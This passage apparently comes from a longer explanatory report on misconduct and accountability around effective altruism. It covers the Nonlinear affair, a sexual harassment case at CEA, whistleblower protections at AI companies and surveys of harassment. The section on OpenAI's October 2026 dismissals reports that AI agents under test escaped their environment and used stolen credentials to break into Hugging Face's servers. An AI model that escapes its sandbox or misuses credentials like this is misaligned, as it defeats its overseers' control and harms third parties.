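Nonlinear had begun to lose opportunities before Pace published. As rumours spread in 2022 and 2023, CEA stopped inviting Nonlinear's staff to present at conferences. The two women had asked CEA not to tell Nonlinear about their complaints, so the founders faced consequences for accusations they could not answer, much like Steve in the Community Health team's example. Habryka reasonably argued that a public post would at least give them something definite to rebut.

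Woods wrote that she couldn't sleep or eat and cried more than at any other time in her life. Nonlinear rejected nearly all the accusations but changed how it worked. Its employees now work remotely and no longer live with the founders, it has stopped paying them through a mixture of stipend and expenses, and it hires only assistants who have done the job before. Chloe wrote that after the post was published, the experience felt as if it was in the past and she could talk about it. Both women who made the accusations have remained anonymous in the published exchange.

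Pace thanked Nonlinear for not naming the women, and said he would compare its evidence with his post and acknowledge any factual errors. Lightcone also said it was preparing a fuller response. Almost a year and a half later, TracingWoodgrains noted that no such response had appeared. Pace had made three small corrections in the first days, one of which withdrew the claim that Drew Spartz had intimidated the women.

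TracingWoodgrains went too far in wanting Lightcone to retract the post and apologise, because both sides accept the facts of the shared house, the small cash stipend, the unlicensed driving and the warning to Alice, and a prospective employee would want to know about them. But Pace owed readers a corrected version. Although the original now links to Nonlinear's reply, readers must work out for themselves which of the post's claims still hold.

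Commenters also disagreed about the cause. One blamed bad design, and thought EA was too quick to encourage experiments with loose boundaries and then condemn the people whose experiments failed. Another replied that threatening critics is a failure of character, which no organisational chart would have prevented. A third said that both could be right, and that better boundaries were the practical remedy either way. Written terms are the easiest boundary to set. One freelancer described negotiating terms verbally, emailing them to the client and starting work only after the client confirmed them. Confirming takes seconds when both sides have understood the same thing.

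Nobody appears to have set up a permanent way of doing what Pace did. He offered to have Lightcone continue such work full-time for about $800,000 a year, but otherwise went back to LessWrong, warning people not to assume that there was "a lifeguard on duty". He also thought CEA's Community Health team should probably close because it gave people a false sense of safety. Four of his interviewees had talked to him only on condition that he not share their information with the team. Chana Messinger replied for the team that it did not see pursuing justice as its mission. She said it rarely published findings, partly because this takes so much time, and that confidentiality and legal risk often limited what it could do. She also invited people who distrusted the team to explain why, anonymously if they preferred.

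## The harassment case inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024–2026

When one CEA employee complains about another, the Community Health team normally leaves the matter to CEA's human resources (HR) department. On 27 February 2026 Frances Lorenz, who had worked on EA Global for three years, published *CEA's response to sexual harassment* on the EA Forum under the name Fran (Fran, 2026). The post describes what happened when a colleague, whom she calls "Riley", circulated a document about her. One outside review had found that he harassed her, and a second had found that he sexually harassed her. Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, apologised on 3 March and did not dispute the main facts. Riley does not appear to have given a public account.

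### The document and the nine months

In November 2024 Riley sent a long document to HR, Robinson, his own manager and two other colleagues. It discussed several employees and community members, and described a sexual assault, unconnected to CEA or EA, that Lorenz had suffered that summer. Riley also speculated about her mental health and private life, and mentioned that he had asked her out twice while they were colleagues. Riley and Lorenz were on different teams and shared no projects.

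HR later gave the document to the chief operating officer, and CEA's in-house lawyers also received it. By the end of the case, at least 11 employees had access to it, roughly one in five of the approximately 50 staff CEA reported in its job advertisement *A unique opportunity to be in the room where it happens*. Some of the 11 may have received it only to deal with her complaint.

Nobody officially told Lorenz about the document. A few months later, one recipient told her in confidence, read parts of it aloud and begged her not to let HR know. Lorenz contacted the Community Health team. Her partner wrote on the Forum that the team moved Lorenz's and Riley's teams out of the room they had shared in CEA's Oxford office. As Lorenz understands it, CEA then told the Community Health team to stay out of an HR matter, and HR said it would handle it.

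She heard nothing more. The new rooms are the only protective measure she or her partner describes from this period. Lorenz, who was still recovering from the assault, says her symptoms grew worse and she began to avoid the cafeteria. In August 2025, nine months after Riley sent the document, she complained formally to CEA's legal team.

### Two kinds of harassment and an employer's duty

The UK's Equality Act 2010 defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, such as sex or disability, that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment for them. A manager who keeps telling a woman that women are too emotional to lead may be committing harassment related to her sex, even though nothing he says is sexual. The same test of purpose or effect applies to sexual harassment,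 in which the unwanted conduct is itself of a sexual nature, such as circulating sexual remarks about a colleague.

Either purpose or effect is enough, so a person can harass someone without intending to. Where a case rests on effect, the Act requires whoever decides it to consider how the complainant perceived the conduct, the other circumstances, and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

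The Worker Protection Act 2023 requires employers to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual harassment of their staff. This duty came into force on 26 October 2024, weeks before Riley sent his document. An employee cannot sue over a breach of the duty alone, but a tribunal that upholds a sexual harassment claim can increase the compensation by up to 25% if the employer breached it.

The duty covers only sexual harassment, so the choice of test mattered a great deal to CEA. A finding of harassment was mainly about Riley, but a finding of sexual harassment also called into question whether CEA had done enough to prevent it.

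### The first finding and the appeal

CEA hired outside counsel to decide whether the document amounted to harassment, but its own lawyers conducted the interviews. Those lawyers had received the document themselves and worked for the leaders whose inaction was part of the problem. Lorenz says they told her that Riley had only been exploring whether he should stay at CEA, and that the document was about more than her. She asked to see it, with redactions if necessary. The second investigator later criticised CEA for not showing her any of it before counsel reached a decision. When she published her post, she had still seen only a summary by CEA's lawyers.

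In October 2025 the lawyers told her that outside counsel had found harassment. They had not asked counsel to consider sexual harassment, and later explained that she had never specifically requested it. This is a weak reason, because the lawyers knew that the Act contains two tests and few employees would know that.

Lorenz wanted CEA to keep Riley away from its retreats and from EA Global for a time. Lorenz's job was to organise EA Global, while Riley did not have to attend. CEA issued a no-contact order but continued to invite both of them to the same events. They also worked in the same office, so staff suggested "designated walking paths" and "assigned meal times", among other ideas. CEA offered to pay for a doctor and an occupational health assessment, and promised new policies and training for managers. It said it was also taking other steps that it could not disclose, but Lorenz resigned.

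CEA's refusal to keep Riley out of the conference is hard to reconcile with how it treated other people. In Julia Wise's example, the Community Health team barred "Steve", a composite figure, because of reports he never had a chance to answer. Riley, by contrast, had given his side, and outside counsel had found against him.

Lorenz then appealed to the board. One board member described the matter to her as "an overshared HR document". The board appointed a second outside investigator, who concluded that Riley's conduct was sexual harassment. His report is not public, but Lorenz quotes several passages. The investigator wrote that "reasonable steps were not taken" to prevent sexual harassment when Riley wrote and circulated the document. CEA had told him that its staff valued very candid conversations with their managers, but he did not consider this a mitigating factor. He found it hard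 to understand why no manager had recognised the information as "highly personal and sensitive and therefore inappropriate". According to Lorenz, he saw no evidence that managers had believed harassment was taking place and ignored it.

Some of her conclusions go beyond the passages she quotes. She calls the lack of reasonable steps a breach of the Worker Protection Act. This is a natural reading, because the investigator's wording closely follows the statute, but no tribunal has heard the case. She also attributes the document to misogyny and the inaction of CEA's staff to cowardice. She presents these as her own opinions, and nothing she quotes shows that the investigator shared them.

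### CEA's explanation and Lorenz's answer

Robinson wrote that Riley had complained to HR about a colleague's behaviour, and that an employer must keep such complaints confidential, take them seriously and not punish the person who makes them. Staff concentrated on the complaints and failed to investigate the "inappropriate and excessive content" that came with them. He called CEA's approach too narrow and "too focused on following a standard HR process". He accepted that CEA should have begun an investigation without waiting for Lorenz, and apologised for his own part as well as CEA's. He said that legal limits would generally prevent him from answering questions that required further disclosure.

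Lorenz replied that a document Riley had sent to five people, some of them outside HR, was not a confidential complaint. She was able to complain about it only because one recipient had disclosed it. She pointed out that Robinson had read it himself and then dealt with her for months as if nothing had happened.

She also said that on the first day HR could have told Riley to stop sharing the document, restricted access to it, and asked him for a new version without other people's private information. It could then have treated his complaint and his conduct towards her as separate matters. This answers Robinson's concern about confidentiality, because Riley could still have complained without fear of punishment for doing so.

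One commenter described a milder version of the situation to four chatbots, and all of them recommended separating the complaint from the private material. Their answers suggest that the remedy was not hard to think of, although the chatbots had an easier task than CEA's managers because the question pointed out the problem that the managers had missed.

Robinson's explanation could account for how staff first read the document. It is less convincing for the months after the Community Health team stepped in, because by then HR had a reason to look again at what Riley had written about Lorenz. It also does not explain why CEA's response remained so limited after outside counsel had found harassment. Commenters asked him about this, but he did not answer in the discussion.

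### Did Lorenz overstate the case?

Most readers supported Lorenz, including several CEA employees who wrote in a personal capacity. One worked in HR and said they had known nothing about the case. The main sceptic later deleted their comments, but other people's replies quote much of them. The sceptic argued that HR should not alert the subject of a complaint or retaliate against the person who made it. They also said that nobody in the discussion had seen the document, and that it probably read like a messy complaint with too much personal detail. An organisation that had paid for Lorenz's lawyer and never tried to silence her, they added, was "not staffed by monsters".

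Readers could not judge the document themselves, but two outside reviews had assessed it, and CEA, which has a copy, has not disputed Lorenz's description. The argument about HR procedure depends on Riley having complained about her. Robinson did not say whom the complaint concerned, and her partner wrote that nobody at CEA had raised any concern about her behaviour during the nine months. Even if Riley had complained about her, that would have been a reason not to discuss his complaint with her, but not to leave a description of her assault in circulation.

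Lorenz agreed that her former colleagues were not monsters. She wrote that leaders had unknowingly enabled harassment through negligence and ignorance, and that readers could reasonably disagree about whether anyone should lose their job.

Another commenter worried about a rule against ever discussing a colleague's troubles, since someone who tells a manager that a co-worker is struggling after a bereavement may be acting out of kindness. This is a fair point, but that person can ask the manager to check on the colleague without describing what happened to them or sending the description to several people.

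The most plausible explanation for why so many people failed to act came from a commenter who tried to imagine their incentives. Taking the problem seriously would have meant disciplining Riley, risking an accusation of retaliation, and having an excruciating conversation with Lorenz. Overlooking it had no consequences for them as long as Lorenz never found out. This explanation is speculative, but it doesn't assume malice, and it fits the investigator's reported conclusion that managers had not recognised the harassment.

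### Why earlier reforms did not help

After EV's investigation of Owen Cotton-Barratt, the Community Health team began to involve a second person in most cases. A second opinion is useful when that person examines the question independently. Riley's document had five readers from the start, but they all received it as Riley's complaint, and each could assume that HR was dealing with any problems with it. As far as Lorenz knows, none of them reported it.

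According to Lorenz, CEA had also updated its anti-harassment policy after an earlier case. The policy required managers who observed suspected harassment to take appropriate steps or face disciplinary action. But Riley had sent his document to several of the people designated to receive harassment reports, and nobody outside the group was in a position to notice that they hadn't followed the policy.

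In her appeal, Lorenz complained that CEA had never investigated those managers. CEA replied that it had wanted to decide quickly for her benefit, but nobody had asked her whether she wanted this. CEA could have decided her complaint first and examined the managers' conduct afterwards.

The Community Health team responded when Lorenz approached it, which makes the decision to exclude it look especially unfortunate. The team's job is to help the wider community, and because it works for CEA, it could not credibly have investigated Robinson, who runs the organisation. These were reasons to exclude it, but HR had the same conflict of interest, and HR's own handling of the document was also in question.

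According to CEA's staff profile *Zachary Robinson*, Robinson also headed EV US, CEA's legal sponsor, so only trustees could oversee his part in the case. Lorenz's appeal did not reach the board until she had resigned. CEA needed a rule that any complaint in which the chief executive is a witness goes straight to the board or to an outside investigator. The board would then have been responsible for the first investigation, including the interviews.

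The recipient who told Lorenz about the document did so privately, and one commenter asked why the recipient had not raised her concerns inside CEA. Her fear of getting into trouble is a likely reason. Without the warning, Lorenz would not have known about the document, but a private warning could not oblige anyone at CEA to act.

Lorenz blamed a habit of asking what Riley had meant instead of what he had done. She thought that an organisation that assumes everyone is honest and well-intentioned, and then judges misconduct mainly by intent, will almost never find abuse. Cotton-Barratt joined the discussion and agreed that focusing on intent causes problems, because it shifts attention from a person's bad experience to whether somebody else is a bad person, which prompts friends to defend the accused. He also suggested, as "pure speculation", that the recipients had felt uneasy but distrusted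 the feeling, because EA teaches people to be wary of moral intuitions they can't justify. The law supports Lorenz on intent, since conduct can count as harassment because of its effect alone.

### The settlement

In a settlement agreement, an employee gives up legal claims against an employer, usually in return for money. In the UK, the agreement binds employees only if they have taken independent advice, so employers often pay for the lawyer, as CEA did for Lorenz. Many settlements also contain a confidentiality clause, which restricts what the employee may say about the dispute. Some complainants want one because it protects their privacy. But the clause can also prevent future colleagues from learning about misconduct, and it lets the organisation present its own version unopposed.

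A board member raised the possibility of a settlement during the appeal. Lorenz told him she intended to write about her experience and would not sign anything that prevented it. CEA agreed to leave out a confidentiality clause, which surprised her lawyer. She says CEA never tried to discourage her from writing. She has not disclosed the amount of compensation.

This was much more open than the agreement Leverage asked its departing staff to sign, which included a promise to be generally positive about one another. Lorenz gave CEA credit for it but doubted that the decision was purely selfless. Without a settlement, she could have both published her account and taken CEA to a tribunal. Another commenter thought an organisation deserves less credit the longer it takes to accept responsibility, and that CEA had taken a long time.

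Robinson contacted Lorenz on the day the second investigator delivered his report, and CEA sent her a written apology that she found genuine. She still does not know why CEA's attitude changed. The stronger finding is enough to explain the change, but by then the board also knew that she planned to publish, and a respected senior man in the community had told Robinson he was concerned. No public evidence shows which of these mattered most.

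In the discussion, a commenter who knew American law recommended seeing a lawyer early, because HR and the company's lawyers represent the employer and the deadline for some claims is only 180 days. Lorenz added that British deadlines are strict too, and that employees can take a colleague or union representative to a grievance hearing. She had made a subject access request, which requires an organisation to hand over the personal data it holds about someone. CEA had until 8 March 2026 to comply. A reader asked in June whether the data had arrived, and the thread shows no reply.

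### What CEA changed

| Change | What it might have done in this case |
|---|---|
| Riley left after CEA began a process that led to his resignation | It would have let Lorenz work in the office without meeting him, but she had already resigned |
| CEA hired an HR manager with experience of investigations | An experienced manager might have separated Riley's complaint from the private material at once |
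| CEA introduced a policy on professional and personal interactions | It could have told recipients what to do with such a document, though the existing policy already required them to act |
| CEA began several forms of training | It might have helped managers recognise sexual harassment in writing |
| CEA planned further hires | The benefit depends on whether any of them can challenge senior staff |

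Lorenz welcomed the new HR manager but found the policy "ineffective and scrambled". She said it seemed to refer to her case in general terms and then instruct employees on how to respond. CEA does not appear to have published the policy, so outsiders cannot check her description. Apart Research has published its rules on workplace relationships. One requires people to disclose an existing relationship as soon as they become their partner's manager, but Riley would have had nothing to disclose under that rule, and neither would Martin in the invented complaint.

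Readers also disagreed about whether colleagues should ask each other out at all. One thought it unprofessional in any small team. Others saw no problem if neither person manages the other and both respect a refusal. A third suggestion was to allow only one invitation, because the other person then knows about the interest and can respond later if they change their mind. The one-invitation limit is the most practical rule for an organisation of 50 people, because it allows relationships that both people want and would have ruled out Riley's second invitation.

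Robinson said that the investigator's only forward-looking recommendation was training. He thought it naive to expect traditional HR training to solve everything, and wanted staff to take more responsibility for preventing harassment and acting when it occurs. One commenter asked how much experience CEA's HR staff had gained outside EA before 2024. If they already had a lot, hiring another experienced person may change less than CEA hopes.

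Some readers, including former CEA employee Shakeel Hashim, wanted resignations. The chief operating officer had left by the time Lorenz published her post, but neither Lorenz nor Robinson linked the departure to the case. Robinson was still running CEA in November 2026. According to Zach and Oscar, the number of people using CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025. Lorenz wrote that she had found it hard to watch CEA discuss growth while her complaint went on behind the scenes.

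As of December 2026, neither CEA nor its board appears to have announced further action or said whether any manager was disciplined. CEA may owe its managers confidentiality, but the board could still publish a summary of the investigator's conclusions about CEA itself, with Lorenz's agreement and without private details, as EV's boards did in the Cotton-Barratt case. Until it does, outsiders have only the passages Lorenz chose to quote and Robinson's brief description.

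In the autumn of 2026, Robinson announced that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform at its events because he did not believe Caroline Ellison had shown that she had changed. Readers of Lorenz's post had asked CEA for similar evidence that it had changed. In October, Lorenz (2026) used *Discrimination in AI safety* to invite others to report harassment, as part of a campaign for minimum standards that she had started with two other women.

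## Speaking up inside AI companies

Frances Lorenz could publish her account because CEA had left a confidentiality clause out of her settlement. Employees of AI companies rarely have that freedom. Many of them came to their jobs through EA or AI-safety research. They may want to report a danger to the public rather than a colleague's behaviour, and the evidence usually belongs to their employer.

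### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's property, over several years. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risking their vested equity. The agreement also forbade them to mention it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees who said nothing were content or bound by the agreement.

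Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article by advocates of stronger protection, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down within days of the press coverage. It said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, removed the terms from its exit papers, and released former employees from the non-disparagement promise unless the promise was mutual. Never having cancelled equity is only a partial defence, because the threat of losing that much money can silence people even if nobody carries it out.

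Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

### The right to warn

OpenAI's reversal left its confidentiality agreements in place. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it relies only on public facts, while a confidentiality agreement forbids revealing internal information, whether or not the employee is criticizing the company. A former employee released from non-disparagement terms can therefore call the company reckless, but can't share internal test results that might support the claim.

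On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to speak up. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they cover illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Whistleblower Network News counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

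They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism about risks, and no company may punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Staff and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Staff may also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

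The last request goes furthest. The signatories accepted that employees should try the anonymous process first, but only once a company had created one. William Saunders, one of the signatories, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that trade secrets are only a small part of what companies keep confidential. He uses the term for information that would help a competitor copy the system, so minutes of a meeting at which managers dismissed a failed safety test would be confidential but not a trade secret. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle who decides that the other routes have failed. An employee may sincerely believe they have failed even when the board has listened carefully and disagreed.

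Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling the company reckless but offering few details. Giving details might have broken the agreements they wanted companies to relax, but without details readers had little basis for judging how serious the problems were.

### Channels and legal protection

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, which includes an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation. That month, Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Insiders who are deciding whether to report a concern can also use Third Opinion, a service created by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Karl Koch founded. It lets them anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential details. The experts can say whether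 a worry is well founded, but they can't protect anyone's job, and an insider close to breaking an agreement needs a lawyer.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, according to the summary on Plural Policy, a legislation tracker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins a case. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that companies may not use any rule or contract to prevent such disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers or authorised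 investigators. Employees who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they had reasonable cause for their belief.

Suppose Nora tests models for dangerous behaviour at a large AI company in San Francisco, and finds that the company released a model without a test that its published safety framework required. SB 53 requires the company to follow that framework, so she can report the violation to the attorney general. If the company ran the test but Nora thinks it was too easy to pass, there may be no violation, and she would need reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold for such a risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that might expose thousands of medical records would probably not meet it. The Act also wouldn't protect Nora for telling a newspaper.

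Whether the Act protects Nora also depends on her job. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who came across the same evidence would have to rely on general employment law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes. Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap because the industry hires outsiders to test its models. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticised the Act, but welcomed its secure reporting channel and the requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace.

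The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. From August 2026, it also covers reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. But it protects only reports of breaches, while California's law also protects warnings about a catastrophic risk even when no law has been broken.

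The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill and extending them to contractors. Congress had passed neither version by late August.

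Even under a good law, an employee has to show why the company acted against them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell which account is true.

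### The dismissals of October 2026

The same difficulty arises with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed about nine months later. Chan (2026) reported the background for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

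News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it added that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

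The researchers replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026), a letter to three OpenAI bodies that oversee or advise on safety, and in separate posts online.

| Researcher | Conduct in question, by the researcher's account | The researcher's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, a reason OpenAI gave him only verbally | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to it was his job |
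| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting and later asked IT to remove the access; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Contact with outsiders about commitments to keep AI systems monitorable | Senior people knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Only Korbak's account fits the common description of the case as a dispute about METR. All three denied leaking information about the design of Astra, a recent OpenAI model, to a news site. They said they had also heard rumours about a memo to the board, which nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. If so, they could not answer an allegation that was already affecting their reputations.

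OpenAI and Korbak and his colleagues mainly disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing some of them during the Hugging Face investigation. They say Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies as they stood, which stops short of saying he succeeded. OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the three broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. It may owe them some privacy, and details could expose the information itself, but it could publish the relevant policy and the date it took effect. That would show whether the rule was as clear as OpenAI says.

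SB 53 might not have helped Korbak. The Act does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of disclosures, even evaluators the company has invited in, and the researchers make no claim under it in their letter.

Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they can deter others from speaking up. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI could reduce that fear by setting out how employees may work with outside organisations, as the letter recommends. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* covered a similar case in 2024. One of the two, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the supposed leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI that he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said it did not dismiss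 him for the concerns he had raised.

### Directors, resignations and public statements

Unlike an employee, a board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It gave little further explanation, and Altman returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Three directors whom Fortune describes as focused on safety lost their seats. One was Tasha McCauley, who had been a trustee of EV UK when FTX collapsed. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the company, later concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

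Employees who resign can speak more freely, but they lose their job and their access to new information. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The Straits Times reported that the speaker of the New York City Council had asked him to testify (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that after Coxon's resignation went viral, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation prompted the essay.

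Outsiders have also put pressure on AI companies. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. In Anthropic's favour, Amodei had already called for a slowdown and the company had pledged to slow its own development. Most signatories could criticise what Anthropic had published but had no access to its internal evidence.

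### Secrecy and accountability

Some secrecy protects the public. The agents that reached Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, and publishing its details before anyone had fixed it would have helped criminals. A thief who obtained a powerful model could remove its safeguards. A company also can't let each employee decide alone what is safe to share. Balesni may have removed every sensitive detail from his documents, but if he had missed one, nobody could have made it secret again.

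Yet the company also decides what counts as sensitive, and it has commercial and legal reasons to define the term broadly. Publishing a failed safety test may embarrass the company without helping an attacker. If only the company can see the result, the public has to trust the organisation with the most to lose from disclosing it.

The most promising compromise is to give sensitive information to someone independent who can keep it secret. Under SB 53, developers must send summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the broader approach as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the power to check their claims, and reports that the Act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The approach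 depends on officials having enough expertise to notice when a summary leaves something out.

Evaluators such as METR have that expertise, but they work inside a company by invitation, and the company can limit what they see. Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. For this access to work, staff need to know before an incident what they may tell an evaluator, and evaluators need a right to complain to a regulator if the company restricts their access.

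## How common misconduct is, and the 2026 campaign for minimum standards

An account like Frances Lorenz's can show how an organisation mishandled one complaint, but not how many other people have had similar experiences. Surveys of the EA community help a little, although most of their questions are about satisfaction and trust, and few are directly about harassment.

### What the surveys found

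Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly runs the EA Survey of people in the movement. The 2024 survey, announced in *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, covered topics such as people's satisfaction with the community, whether they expected to stay, and their mental health. The 2,078 respondents rated their satisfaction at 7.11 on average on a 10-point scale, compared with 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020, a decline small enough to be due to chance. Men averaged 7.24 and everyone else 6.88. That gap is probably not due to chance, but it is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

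About 86% thought they would probably still be involved in three years. About 37% said EA had improved their mental health, and 14% said it had harmed it. Highly engaged people reported harm about twice as often as less engaged people, but they also reported benefits more often.

These answers don't suggest that most women who responded are unhappy in EA, but they are a poor measure of harassment. A woman who was groped by a colleague may still rate the community 8 because she loves her work and her friends, and someone who has never had a bad encounter may rate it 4 because they think it spends too much on AI.

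A smaller survey, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, came closer to the subject. It covers 398 people who answered between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, ten months after TIME's article. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 just after FTX collapsed. Of the 304 people who wrote down reasons for being dissatisfied, 38% mentioned diversity and inclusion, a category that included complaints of sexism and racism. Only 3%, or about nine people, gave scandals involving harassment as a very important reason.

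Nobody asked respondents whether they had experienced harassment, so that 3% doesn't measure how many had. Some of the nine may have been angry about how an organisation treated someone else, and other respondents who had experienced harassment may have written about another subject or left the box empty.

Most respondents trusted CEA at least somewhat, but clearly less than they trusted Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours. CEA takes complaints, and people are less likely to confide in an organisation they distrust. However, the question was about CEA as a whole, and some respondents may have thought better or worse of the Community Health team. The survey also predates Lorenz's case and the published findings on Owen Cotton-Barratt.

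The biggest gap in all these surveys is the people who have left, so a community can appear safer because it has driven people away. Suppose 100 women join a community, ten experience harassment, and six of those ten leave. A survey of the 94 who remain would find four cases, or about 4%, when the true figure was 10%.

Rethink Priorities said that very dissatisfied people might be less likely to respond, but might also be more eager to. One reader thought the first was more likely. Between the two surveys after FTX's collapse, fewer people gave ratings of 9 or 10 and more gave ratings of 3 to 5, but the number giving the lowest ratings did not grow. One would expect this if the unhappiest people had stopped answering, but it doesn't prove that they had.

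### Why counting complaints does not help

Complaints are a poor substitute for a survey because their number depends on how willing people are to report. Suppose a community has 50 incidents of harassment in a year and people report a fifth of them, which makes 10 complaints. The organisers then appoint a contact person whom members trust, and the next year people report half of 40 incidents, which makes 20 complaints. Complaints have doubled even though harassment has fallen by a fifth. Organisers who only want a low count therefore have an incentive to make the contact person harder to find.

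It is also hard to estimate the rate of misconduct from complaints. Julia Wise received about 20 a year, and CEA counts about 10,000 people as active in its programmes, which would make one complaint a year for every 500 people. But some of the accused had attended only one event, years before, so they may not belong in that 10,000, and many incidents never reach CEA.

Formal complaints can miss much of the sexual harassment that happens at work. *Sexual harassment at work* (Corbett, Warner and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 38% of American women and 14% of men said they had experienced it. Only about 12.5% of women and 5% of men had filed a formal complaint. These figures can't be compared with the EA numbers to decide which group is safer, because they cover a different population and answer a different question.

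Journalists' interviews have a similar limitation. A Bloomberg article quoted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* called sexual harassment and abuse "distressingly common" among rationalists, effective altruists and AI-safety researchers, citing interviews with eight women. Eight detailed accounts are good evidence that a problem exists and of how it arises, but they can't show what share of women it affects.

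A better survey would describe specific behaviour, such as touching someone after they have said no, because many people don't call what happened to them "harassment". It would ask about a fixed period and where the incident took place, so that conference organisers could separate incidents at their own events from those at private parties. It would also need to reach former members, perhaps through old conference registrations. Rethink Priorities was distributing a separate harassment survey for CEA in the same weeks as its satisfaction survey. Asking about harassment directly is the right approach, but a survey that people find through the EA Forum will still miss many former members.

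### Private lists

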